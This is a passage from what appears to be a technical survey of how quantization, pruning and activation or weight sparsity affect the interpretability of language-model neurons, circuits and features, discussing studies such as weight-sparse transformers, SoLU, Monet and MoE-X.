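The researchers tested whether justifications were faithful by putting a hint towards an answer in the prompt and checking whether the justification mentioned it. For the edits, they checked whether each one actually changed the model's answer. Quality fell by up to 4.4 percent and faithfulness by up to 3.9 percent. In a study with 48 people, ratings of coherence and trustworthiness fell by up to 8.5 percent.

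The decline was not universal. On one dataset, the original Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer after 64.8 percent of its edits, and all five quantized versions did so slightly more often, at 65.4 to 68.6 percent. Larger models stayed more faithful under quantization, but the quality of their explanations did not reliably hold up better than that of smaller models. These tests evaluate what a model can write about itself, so even a fluent, faithful explanation would not show that a neuron or circuit has kept its role.

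### How larger models respond to damage

How well a network compensates for damage may depend on its size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured this in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They used the same kind of name-completion task as Faumi's pruning study and damaged the attention heads that retrieve the right name.

The researchers measured the direct damage D as the amount that the targeted heads no longer add to the right name's lead over the wrong one. The loss that remains at the output is

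H = D − (R + B + N)

R is the gain when heads that normally suppress the correct name suppress it less. B is the change in the contributions of all other heads and feed-forward layers, and N is the effect of the final normalization.

When the researchers switched off enough retrieval heads to make D equal to 0.5, the smallest model compensated by about 0.55, so its output slightly improved. In the largest model, about 0.38 of the 0.5 loss remained after compensation. One reason is that the smallest model normally suppresses the right name much more, by 1.1 compared with 0.2 in the largest, so there is more suppression to lift when retrieval weakens.

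They also tested two kinds of compression. Rounding only the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits gave a similar trend, with the share of damage reaching the output rising from 55 percent in the smallest model to 91 percent in the largest. Removing half of all attention heads gave weaker support for the trend. Compensation shrank as models grew when the removed set included many retrieval heads, but showed no steady trend when the researchers chose heads at random.

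The study mainly compares models after similar amounts of damage, although its title suggests that compression hurts larger models more. Rounding may cause less damage in larger models. Two of the middle-sized models never reached the target of 0.5 at 4 bits, even after the researchers rounded 40 heads in one and 170 in the other.

When Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, quantized whole Qwen3 models with GPTQ, larger models did better. The table gives the share of above-chance performance that remained:

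| Precision | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 70.8% | 95.4% | 98.1% |
| 3 bits | 30.6% | 72.4% | 87.9% |
| 2 bits | 6.3% | 2.5% | 8.4% |

Errors also grew less from layer to layer in the larger models. Quantization damage depends on training as well as size. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) found that the damage rises abruptly when developers lower the learning rate near the end of training.

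The evidence therefore does not predict that ordinary 4-bit quantization will do more harm to frontier models, but it suggests that if compression happens to damage the parts behind one ability, a large model may compensate less than a small one. This evidence comes from one simple task and dense models of at most 12 billion parameters. Weaker compensation could help interpretation, because the effect of an ablation would reflect the removed part more directly. But the compensation that remained was more spread out in the larger model. It took one head to account for at least 90 percent of the positive response from other heads in the 1-billion-parameter model, and 34 heads in the 12-billion-parameter model.

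### Do features found at full precision survive?

Few studies test this directly. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, applied an SAE trained on the original model to rounded versions of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. A feature survived if its activity before and after rounding had a correlation above 0.9 on the same tokens. The results for Gemma were:

| Bits | Features that survived | Change in perplexity |
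|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved while nearly a fifth of the features fell below the threshold. This contrast is less reliable than it looks because the original model's perplexity was oddly high for Gemma, at 459 in this test and 46 in a second test with longer passages. Also, most of the features lost at 6 and 7 bits became less accurate rather than disappearing, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9.

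Features with high peak activity survived best. At 6 bits, 92 percent of the quarter with the highest peaks survived, compared with 5 percent of the quarter with the lowest. Rare features also tended to survive better than frequent ones, as Borobia and colleagues found after pruning. Duan used only one SAE, so a starting point shared by two SAEs cannot explain this result. Pruning to a similar perplexity damaged mostly the same features as rounding did.

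Duan used the simplest rounding method, so the 12.4 percent figure probably does not apply to carefully quantized 4-bit models. Another study, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), covers quantization methods that developers actually use, but with probes instead of SAEs. Duan trained linear probes to detect properties such as harmful requests and personal information, then applied them without retraining to quantized versions of Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

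Across 840 tests, the median drop in AUC (a score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) was only 0.002 to 0.006, depending on the type of quantization. No probe became unusable by the study's standard. Finetuning lowered AUC much more, by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 percent of tests. One likely reason for the difference from the SAE results is that these probes detect broad properties using the whole activation vector, so many small errors can cancel out.

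A direction that still works for detection may nevertheless have moved. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, examined the direction that separates requests a model should refuse from harmless ones, computed as the difference between their average activations. Two estimates from different prompts will not match perfectly even in one model. Their expected cosine similarity is about

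1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d

where n is the number of prompts of each kind, ρ is the distance between the two averages relative to the spread within each kind, and d is the length of the activation vector. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, n was 89, ρ about 61.3 and d 1,536, which gives 0.982. An earlier study's similarity of 0.996 after quantization is therefore hard to interpret, because it did not report n.

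Varshney compared the refusal direction in each quantized model with the original, using the variation within the quantized model as a baseline. At 8 bits the similarity was 0.9999, with no detectable rotation. At 4 bits it was 0.965, clearly below the baseline of 0.980, so the direction had rotated. Varshney also tested whether the original direction still controls refusal in the quantized model, but withheld the results until human ratings could validate the automatic scoring.

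The best evidence on circuits comes from Zhou and colleagues, who used patching to find that 4-bit models recall facts at the same positions and layers as the originals. Their test is coarser than checking every head and connection in a circuit. All these language-model studies also use dense models, so they don't show how often quantization sends a token to a different expert in an MoE.

### Does lower precision localize a computation?

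Singh and Sajjad came closest to measuring localization directly, by counting the neurons that contributed most to answers on a yes-or-no task. Going from 16 to 4 bits increased the count from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2 but reduced it from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B. Results for the other models were also mixed. The count pools the top neurons from many questions, so it does not measure how many a single answer needs. At 4 bits and above, the main issue is therefore whether findings from the original model still hold in the quantized one. At 2 bits, post-training quantization can destroy the original model's localization, since Zhou and colleagues could no longer find critical positions.

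A model trained at low precision could learn a different way to perform the task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, Li (2024) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Models with normal weights do this by turning the numbers into rotations and combining them. Models whose weights could take only two or three values learned a similar method, not the simpler, more discrete algorithms Li had hoped for. The low-precision models were also noisier, which made them slightly harder to interpret.

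That is a single toy task, and analyses of larger models trained with very few bits seem to be lacking. Such analyses would be worthwhile because about 42 percent of the weights in a 2-billion-parameter BitNet are exactly zero, according to *Sparse-BitNet*. Those zeros form during training, so BitNet may organize its computation around them, as Zhang suggests sparse models do. *Sparse-BitNet* includes suitable pairs of ternary and 16-bit models, with up to 3 billion parameters and trained on the same 50 billion tokens, but compares only their predictions and speed.

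## Activation sparsity and the readability of individual neurons

Activation sparsity varies by token because different neurons are inactive for each one, whereas the zeros in a pruned or ternary model are in its weights and stay the same for every token. Someone explaining how a feed-forward layer handled one token can ignore the inactive neurons, but this is useful only if the active ones are readable.

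### Exact zeros and near zeros

The common activation functions are closely related. Each is equal or close to

f(z) = z × logistic(βz)

for some value of β. With β = 1 this is Swish, also called SiLU, and β = 1.7 comes close to GELU, another smooth function. As β grows, the curve approaches ReLU. For z = −2, Swish gives −0.24, GELU gives −0.05 and ReLU gives exactly 0. A program can skip a neuron at 0 without changing the output at all, but skipping thousands of neurons at −0.05 changes it slightly.

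In a gated layer that uses ReLU for the gates, the program can compute the gates first and, wherever a gate is 0, skip that neuron's other input weights and its output weights. Computing the gates takes about a third of the layer's arithmetic, so about a third remains even if 99 percent of the gates are 0.

### Sparse activations in practice

Li, You and colleagues (2022) found in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* that trained transformers with ReLU use very few neurons at a time. In the language model T5-Base, about 3 percent of neurons were active for an average token, compared with about 50 percent before training. Larger models used a smaller share. In T5's first layer, 93.5 percent of neurons were active on fewer than a tenth of tokens, but every neuron was active on at least a few of the roughly 410,000 tokens tested, so none were dead.

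Li and colleagues also trained one image transformer on random labels and another on images made of random pixels. In both, fewer than 10 percent of the neurons in any layer were active. Li and colleagues suggest that training itself produces sparsity, because the gradient tends to push positive activations down early in training. Sparse activity is therefore not evidence that neurons have learned meaningful categories.

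By then, most developers had moved to smoother functions, which seemed to give slightly better models. *ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) argued for returning to ReLU to make models faster. The researchers switched two pretrained models to ReLU and finetuned them on 30 billion tokens. In Falcon 7B, the share of zeros rose from 1 to 94 percent, computation per token fell by 38 percent, and average accuracy fell from 66.8 to 65.2 percent. In Llama 7B, the share of zeros rose from 0 to 62 percent, computation per token fell by 27 percent, and average accuracy fell from 68.4 to 67.1 percent.

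Later methods keep the smooth function but set small activations to zero. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) keep only the largest activations, as many as are needed to make up a chosen share of the total size. If five neurons have activations of 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4 and the share is 90 percent, the rule keeps the first three and sets the others to zero. Larger models generally tolerated more sparsity before they lost 1 percent of their accuracy, and the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B tolerated about as much as dense models did. The tolerable sparsity also varied between tasks, so neurons that seem negligible on one kind of text may matter on another. According to Szatkowski and colleagues, such methods make models about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast.

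As of 2026, some large models produce exact zeros in their activations, but this is not standard. The clearest example is NVIDIA's Nemotron family, which uses squared ReLU (ReLU followed by squaring). In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured 92.7 percent zeros in the feed-forward layers of Nemotron-H 8B and used them to cut training memory per token by 30 percent. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an MoE that uses squared ReLU inside its experts and selects 6 of 128 routed experts per token. If those experts are as sparse as the layers of Nemotron-H, only about 0.3 percent of a layer's routed neurons are active for a given token.

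Hardware has been the main obstacle, because graphics processors are built for dense arithmetic and skipping scattered zeros often takes longer than multiplying by them. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) describes new low-level code written to avoid this slowdown and models trained with a penalty on the total size of the activations. The 2-billion-parameter model processed text 20.5 percent faster than an ordinary one, with nearly the same accuracy (48.8 against 49.1 percent).

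In a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 neurons per layer, the recommended penalty also cut the average number of active neurons from 911 to fewer than 30. Some tokens still activated more than ten times the average. Pieces of web addresses activated the fewest neurons, and informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated the most, so the tokens an auditor most wants to understand may require examining the most neurons.

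### Few active neurons, several meanings

A list of 30 neurons is much easier to read than a list of 911, but each neuron on the shorter list may still have several meanings. Suppose a neuron is active only on chess notation and Portuguese verb endings, each of which makes up one token in 2,000. The neuron is inactive on 99.9 percent of tokens, so it looks ideal by any measure of activation sparsity even though it is polysemantic.

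For a single token, this may cause little trouble, because the surrounding text shows whether the subject is chess or Portuguese. But it can make general claims about the model wrong. Someone who labelled the neuron "chess" after reading a few examples would wrongly predict that ablating it leaves the model's Portuguese intact.

As in the toy models of superposition, two concepts can be more likely to share a neuron when each appears rarely, because they seldom appear together. If each appears on one token in 2,000, they would coincide by chance on only one token in 4 million. A developer could use the computation saved by sparsity to add neurons, which would let the network represent the two concepts separately, but training would not necessarily separate them.

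### Softmax linear units

An early attempt to make neurons readable by changing the activation function came from Anthropic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function with

SoLU(z) = z ⊙ softmax(z)

where z lists the inputs to all the neurons in a layer. The neurons compete, because the softmax weights add up to 1. If one neuron has an input of 4 and three others have 0, the first keeps an activity of about 3.8. If all four have an input of 1, each drops to 0.25. A feature with its own neuron therefore passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over many neurons shrinks.

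SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. Models with a normalization step added after SoLU predicted text about as well as ordinary ones of the same size, at every size up to 50 billion parameters.

To compare readability, some of the researchers examined 60 random neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading the passages where it was most active. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35 percent to about 60 percent. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33 to 42 percent, a difference of about five neurons out of 60 that could easily be due to chance.

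The normalization step accounts for some of the gain, since a 16-layer model with the extra step but without SoLU scored about halfway between the other two. Normalization also weakens the result because it rescales the whole vector, which can enlarge a feature spread over many neurons after SoLU has shrunk it. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this let the models keep features in superposition at low activity, where a reader who looks only at strong activations would miss them.

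Elhage and colleagues sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right". Its weak activations included many more unrelated cases after normalization than before. The check was informal and covered only one neuron, but performance also recovered once normalization was added, which suggests that normalization lets weak activations carry other features. They warned that SoLU might make some features more readable while hiding others, and could give a false sense of understanding the whole layer.

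They later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their measure. A neuron can have a clear meaning when it is strongly active but several meanings when it is weakly active, so a design that makes strong activations easier to interpret may not help with weak ones.

### Tracing circuits through ordinary neurons

Since then, researchers who trace circuits have mostly replaced neurons with features from SAEs or transcoders. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this switch was premature. One reason it gives is that earlier comparisons used the entries of a feed-forward layer's output instead of its hidden neurons, and features have little reason to line up with those entries.

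The main test used Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model with about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, and a task in which the verb has to agree with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for instance, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The score m is the gap between the two words' scores before the softmax. For each task, the researchers ranked the neurons by their estimated influence on m, kept the top ones as the circuit, and fixed the others at their average activity. They then calculated

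faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m of the full model − m with no neurons)

where "no neurons" means that every neuron is fixed at its average. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3.6 and the model with no neurons 0, faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also did the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving all other neurons free. If the circuit contains everything that matters, this second ratio should be close to 0.

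Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits of output entries, but at first still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by switching to RelP, a different method of estimating influence. RelP makes the model linear around each prompt, much as standard circuit tracing does, but it needs no transcoder and only one backward pass. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect results on both tests.

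These circuits are sparse even though Llama uses Swish. Most of its neurons are active to some degree but make little difference to the choice of verb. Circuit size and activation sparsity are therefore different properties, and the study does not show whether a ReLU model would have smaller circuits. The verb task is also simple, and the circuits leave out attention's contribution. Connections far outnumber neurons: starting from the 1,000 most influential neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80 percent faithfulness.

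In a second test, on readability, Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found 257 influential neurons. They sorted 23 of these, chosen for their meaningful automatic descriptions, into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups match the steps that Anthropic's researchers had used transcoders to find in another model. Changing a group's activity changed the model's top answer in five of the six cases. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state.

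Rescaling one "say a capital" neuron alone made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of the 50 questions of this kind. This is strong evidence that some neurons have a readable, causal role.

The 23 labeled neurons are weaker evidence about neurons in general, because the researchers chose them for their meaningful descriptions and left the other 234 unexplained. Even some of the chosen neurons fit their labels loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

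### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons work as well as dictionary features in circuits, the features may partly be copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on 13 public transcoders for dense Gemma, Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 27 billion parameters.

They first split each neuron in a gated layer into two units, one for positive activity and one for negative. When the neuron is strongly active, each sign corresponds to a different input direction and an opposite effect on the output, so treating both signs as one unit can make the neuron look more mixed than it is. They then kept only the most active units for each token, typically about 50, which gives a Swish model an artificial form of activation sparsity.

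A transcoder feature is a neuron feature if its input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In the late layers of four Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6 to 37 percent of the dictionary but 58 to 83 percent of all feature activations. Both shares were lowest in the smallest model and highest in the largest, and both were much lower in early layers.

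Neuron features were also the most reproducible. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. The table gives the share of features in one transcoder that had a close match in the other, calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Features in the dictionary | Neuron features with a match | Other features with a match |
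|---|---|---|
| About 32,000 | 94% | 9% |
| About 1 million | 91% | 1% |

In one type of transcoder, many of the other features stayed fairly close to their random starting directions. This makes the shared starting point in Borobia and colleagues' pruning study more of a concern.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the whole transcoder and its neuron features alone both scored about 0.3, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. Features that resemble neurons therefore accounted for most of the transcoder's match to the layer's local behaviour.

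Replacing the layer gave more mixed results. Keeping only the most active neurons badly damaged the model's predictions until the researchers trained a linear correction for the output. With the correction, predictions stayed closer to the original model's than with a transcoder, but the transcoder reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the correction was trained partly to preserve predictions, while a standard transcoder is trained only to reconstruct the output.

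Neurons did worse on fine-grained concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers found the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected each phrase, then checked whether the passage that most activated each one contained the phrase. It did for 75.6 percent of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons, even though the neurons had an average AUC of 0.988 as detectors. A neuron can evidently score well on a probing test for one concept when something else activates it most, which is another reason for caution about the high probe scores of neurons in MoE experts.

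The readability results match what Elhage and colleagues came to suspect. In an automated test of whether a unit's examples can be told apart from those of other units, neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the strongest activations, but the neurons' scores dropped noticeably when the examples covered the full range. Keeping only the most active neurons therefore makes them look more readable partly because it discards the activations that are hardest to explain.

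Transcoders can sometimes separate the meanings mixed together in a neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in the layer studied, which has no neuron dedicated to "red". The transcoder has features that combine two to four neurons and respond only to "red". A reader could get the same information by checking which neurons are active together, but would then have to describe combinations as well as single neurons.

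MoE models may need such combinations less often because they have more neurons. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the best neuron's top passage contained the phrase in 20.1 percent of cases. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with fewer than four features per neuron, which in practice rules out transcoders for MoE layers. But their evidence on MoE models is preliminary, and they used no systematic human ratings for any model. MoE-X is a more direct test of whether the two kinds of sparsity help together, because it was designed to combine routing with sparse neurons inside each expert.

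## Models trained to be sparse for the sake of interpretation

Researchers who care more about interpretability than cost can make a model much sparser than a developer would, or make it sparse in places where sparsity saves nothing. Their experiments show how interpretable sparse models can become and which of their design choices a developer could afford.

### Keeping most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while keeping most weights at zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could therefore read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which made it hard to spread one concept over many neurons.

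After every training step, the program keeps the weights in each matrix that are largest in magnitude and sets the rest to zero. A zero weight can return only if a single update makes it larger in magnitude than one of the weights being kept. The matrices start out dense, and the permitted number of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training, which made training considerably more effective. The models also keep only the largest quarter of activations at most points in the network.

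To compare circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. Their circuits consist of nodes, such as neurons and single channels of attention heads, and edges, which are the nonzero weights between nodes. They found the circuits as follows:

1. They gave every node a switch that either leaves it alone or fixes it at its average activity over the training data.
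2. They trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few free nodes as possible.
3. They kept the smallest set of nodes that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right token.

A sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code about equally well, and the ratio was similar for stricter and looser performance targets. Holding only a circuit's nodes at fixed values, with the rest of the model intact, badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

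Part of the difference comes from measuring size in edges. In a dense model, ten neurons that read from ten entries have 100 edges, while in a sparse model they might have 15. Fewer edges make a circuit easier to explain, but even Zhang's pruned circuits were up to nine times smaller when measured in edges, despite having slightly more nodes. The small absolute size of some circuits is a stronger sign that sparse training helps. One has 12 nodes, compared with about 11,000 in Zhang's image classifiers, although the Python tasks are also much simpler.

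### Two circuits explained

The 12-node circuit decides whether a string in Python should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It works in three steps:

1. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the neuron that responds to both kinds to locate the opening mark.
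3. The head copies the other neuron's value to the current position. A positive value favours a double closing mark and a negative value favours a single one.

The circuit has nine edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, so someone could plausibly find it by reading the weights, without knowing the task in advance.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, so the explanation predicted that the model would treat long nested lists as flat, and it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite error. Dense models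 of similar ability also failed on long lists. Because the explanation led the researchers to errors they had not yet seen, it has better support than a label that only fits known examples.

These are favourable cases because Gao and colleagues chose three tasks that looked simple. They spent about a day on each, and only partly explained the third circuit, which tracks a variable's type. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the explanation have another 1,217.

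Fixing unused nodes at their averages is also a fairly lenient test. The circuits did much worse on a stricter test that replaces the unused nodes' values with values from random training text. Drori, who trained similar models, titled a 2026 post about them *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

### Bridges to dense models and the cost of sparse weights

A sparse model can also help explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to pair with an existing dense model, connecting the two with a bridge before each attention and feed-forward layer. Each bridge has one map that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and another that translates them back. The training loss penalizes translation errors. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids that begin in one model and finish in the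 other.

In one test, the dense model was about to close a double-quoted string. The researchers changed the sparse model's quotation-type channel to its value for single quotes and translated that change through the bridge. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. The effect was weaker when they made a similar change to a channel that indicates whether a line should end in a colon. Both models had only four layers, and the researchers picked the channels by hand, so this is an early demonstration.

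Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. Most of an H100 graphics processor's speed, about 989 trillion operations per second, comes from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers and can't skip scattered zeros. Its general-purpose units can skip them, but they perform only about 60 trillion operations per second and were faster only when fewer than 1 percent of the weights were nonzero. Processors also support a regular pattern with two zeros in every four weights, but this at most doubles the speed. Training also requires computing updates for the zero weights, in case any become nonzero again.

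Wider models with the same number of nonzero weights made better predictions and had smaller circuits. Training on more text also improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas OLMoE uses a billion weights for every token.

### Describing single weights

A weight in a readable circuit may do something different on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short description can cover everything a single weight does. They removed one weight at a time from the feed-forward layers and found the tokens where predictions changed most. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions as small Python functions, such as one that checks whether the token is "import"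 or "from".

Each description had to pass two checks. Let L₀ be the original loss, L₁ the loss without the weight, L_in the loss when the weight remains only where the description applies, and L_out the loss when it remains only elsewhere. Then

recovery = (L₁ − L_in) / (L₁ − L₀), inverse = (L₁ − L_out) / (L₁ − L₀)

A description passes if its recovery is at least 0.75 and its inverse is at most 0.25. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010. If keeping the weight only where the description applies gives a loss of 2.0001, that undoes 90% of the increase, so recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only elsewhere gives 2.0009, that undoes 10%, so inverse is 0.1 and the description passes.

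The inverse check adds less than it seems to, because recovery and inverse always add up to 1 if a weight's effect on each token is separate from its effect on the others. A description that applied to every token would pass both checks. An additional limit rules this out by allowing a description to apply to at most half of all tokens, which is generous. The limit is the same for every model, so it does not obviously favour the sparse ones.

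| Model | Weights that pass on the text used to write the description | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse Python model from OpenAI | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover nonzero weights only. Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data, and the sparse one had about six times as many describable weights. Some of that gap may come from measurement, because a sparse model uses far fewer weights, so each tends to have a larger effect that is easier to separate from noise.

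Even in the best model, 85 percent of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. More weights may be describable, because the Python functions mostly look for particular tokens and can't express a meaning such as "this phrase refers to a person". The functions also describe when a weight matters but not what it does. Still, descriptions of single weights can include detail that a label for the whole neuron would leave out. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers, and the descriptions of its nine input weights separate one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

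### Monet and its quarter of a million experts

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models can also be designed to be interpretable. Ordinary MoE layers have too few experts to give each topic its own, as Lasy and colleagues pointed out. *MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using 262,144 experts per layer.

They avoided storing all those experts by cutting each one in half. A layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and any first half can join any second half, which gives 512 × 512 experts. Without the bias terms, expert (i, j) computes

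Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx)

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, each expert has 16 neurons and each token's vector has 2,048 entries. Storing every expert separately would take about 17 billion weights per layer. Storing the halves takes about 34 million, the same as a dense layer with 8,192 neurons. A second version, which performed better, divides each expert's neurons into a left and a right group instead.

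This saving means the experts are not independent. Each half belongs to 512 experts, so retraining one expert would change many others. The 262,144 experts are combinations of 1,024 stored halves, and labelling them all would take more work than labelling the layer's 8,192 neurons.

Monet's routing also doesn't save computation, which is the usual reason for routing. One router scores the first halves of the experts and another scores the second halves, and an expert's weight is the product of its two scores. With so many experts, running only the selected ones would be impractical on current hardware, so the layer computes every half for every token and then multiplies most of the results by zero. The 1.4-billion-parameter model used 8 percent more computation than a dense model of similar size. It averaged 47.8 percent on eight tests, compared with 48.4 percent for the dense model. At about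 4 billion parameters, Monet averaged 51.1 percent and the dense model 52.0 percent.

Some of Monet's experts look very specific. One responds to "Bay" in place names and another to "Bay" in "Bayesian". Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how many experts are this clear. Their main evidence comes from removing experts.

They assigned an expert to a subject if its routing probability there was at least twice as high as in any other subject. Removing the experts for one of 14 subjects usually lowered accuracy on that subject much more than on the others. The target subject lost about 2.7 percentage points on average, with a range of 0.4 to 5.5. That is a larger share of the model's knowledge than it seems, because the model scored only about 35 percent on a test where guessing gives 25. The model still probably kept most of that knowledge, so "removing knowledge" is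 too strong a description.

A Monet model trained on code gave clearer results. The researchers let it make 100 attempts at each programming problem and counted the problems it solved at least once. Removing one language's experts lowered the share of problems it solved in that language by 9 to 31 percentage points, and in the other five languages by about 1 to 2 points on average. In some published examples, the model without its Python experts answered Python problems with shell commands or C code, so those experts may have mattered more for writing Python than for solving the problems.

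Park and colleagues also removed the 4.1 percent of experts whose use was most correlated with toxic text. A standard toxicity score on provocative prompts fell from 0.80 to 0.66, while average test performance stayed the same. Removing 14.4 percent lowered the toxicity score to 0.55 and reduced average test performance by about one point.

These effects are more selective than most of those in Command A+, where only the Arabic experts passed Salomone and colleagues' strict test. But the two studies used different tests, and the Monet models are far smaller than Command A+.

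### MoE-X and sparse neurons inside experts

A few large experts can also be interpretable if most of their neurons are inactive. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, started from the observation that an MoE layer is equivalent to one very wide layer in which most neurons are inactive. In early experiments with dense models, neurons were easier to interpret when layers were wider and, usually, when activations were sparser.

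Their design, MoE-X, uses ReLU inside the experts and routes each token to the experts that should have the fewest active neurons. Counting those neurons exactly would mean running every expert. The router instead treats an expert's weights as random draws from a bell curve and estimates

share of active neurons ≈ Φ(μ/σ)

Here μ and σ are the expected mean and standard deviation of the neurons' inputs for the token, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. The predicted share of active neurons is 16 percent when μ/σ is −1 and about 2 percent when it is −2.

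Yang and colleagues trained models on written records of chess games, where the true state of the board is always known. They measured coverage, which is how well the best single neuron detects each property of the board on average, and reconstruction, which is how well the neurons together reveal the board. All the models used the same number of active parameters and predicted moves about equally well.

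| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense with GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense with ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Monet, first version | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Standard MoE | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Standard MoE with ReLU | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

ReLU accounted for most of the gain in reconstruction over a standard MoE, and the special router added only about 0.01. About 166 of the 4,096 neurons available to a token were active with ReLU, compared with nearly all of them with GELU. But ReLU lowered both scores in the dense model, so sparse neurons helped here only when combined with routing.

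Like the probing scores of Herbst and colleagues, the coverage scores depend on the best of many neurons, so they tend to be higher when there are more neurons to choose from. The MoE layers have 16,384 neurons, while the dense layer has 4,096. This difference can't explain why ReLU improved reconstruction in the MoE, which had the same number of neurons with and without ReLU.

Monet's low score suggests that a model designed to be interpretable may not be. Yang and colleagues suspect that its paired routers keep experts from acting independently. Another possible reason for the low score is that the test scores neurons, while Monet's designers wanted people to interpret whole experts.

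On ordinary text, a small MoE-X model had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 18.4 for a standard MoE and 22.8 for a dense GPT-2. Inserting an SAE into GPT-2 raised its perplexity to 31.6. In a test of automatic labels, the small MoE-X model's neurons did about as well as the SAE's features, and a medium-sized model's neurons did better. However, the medium model also had the advantage of being larger than the small GPT-2 that the SAE came from.

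### Router design and very small experts

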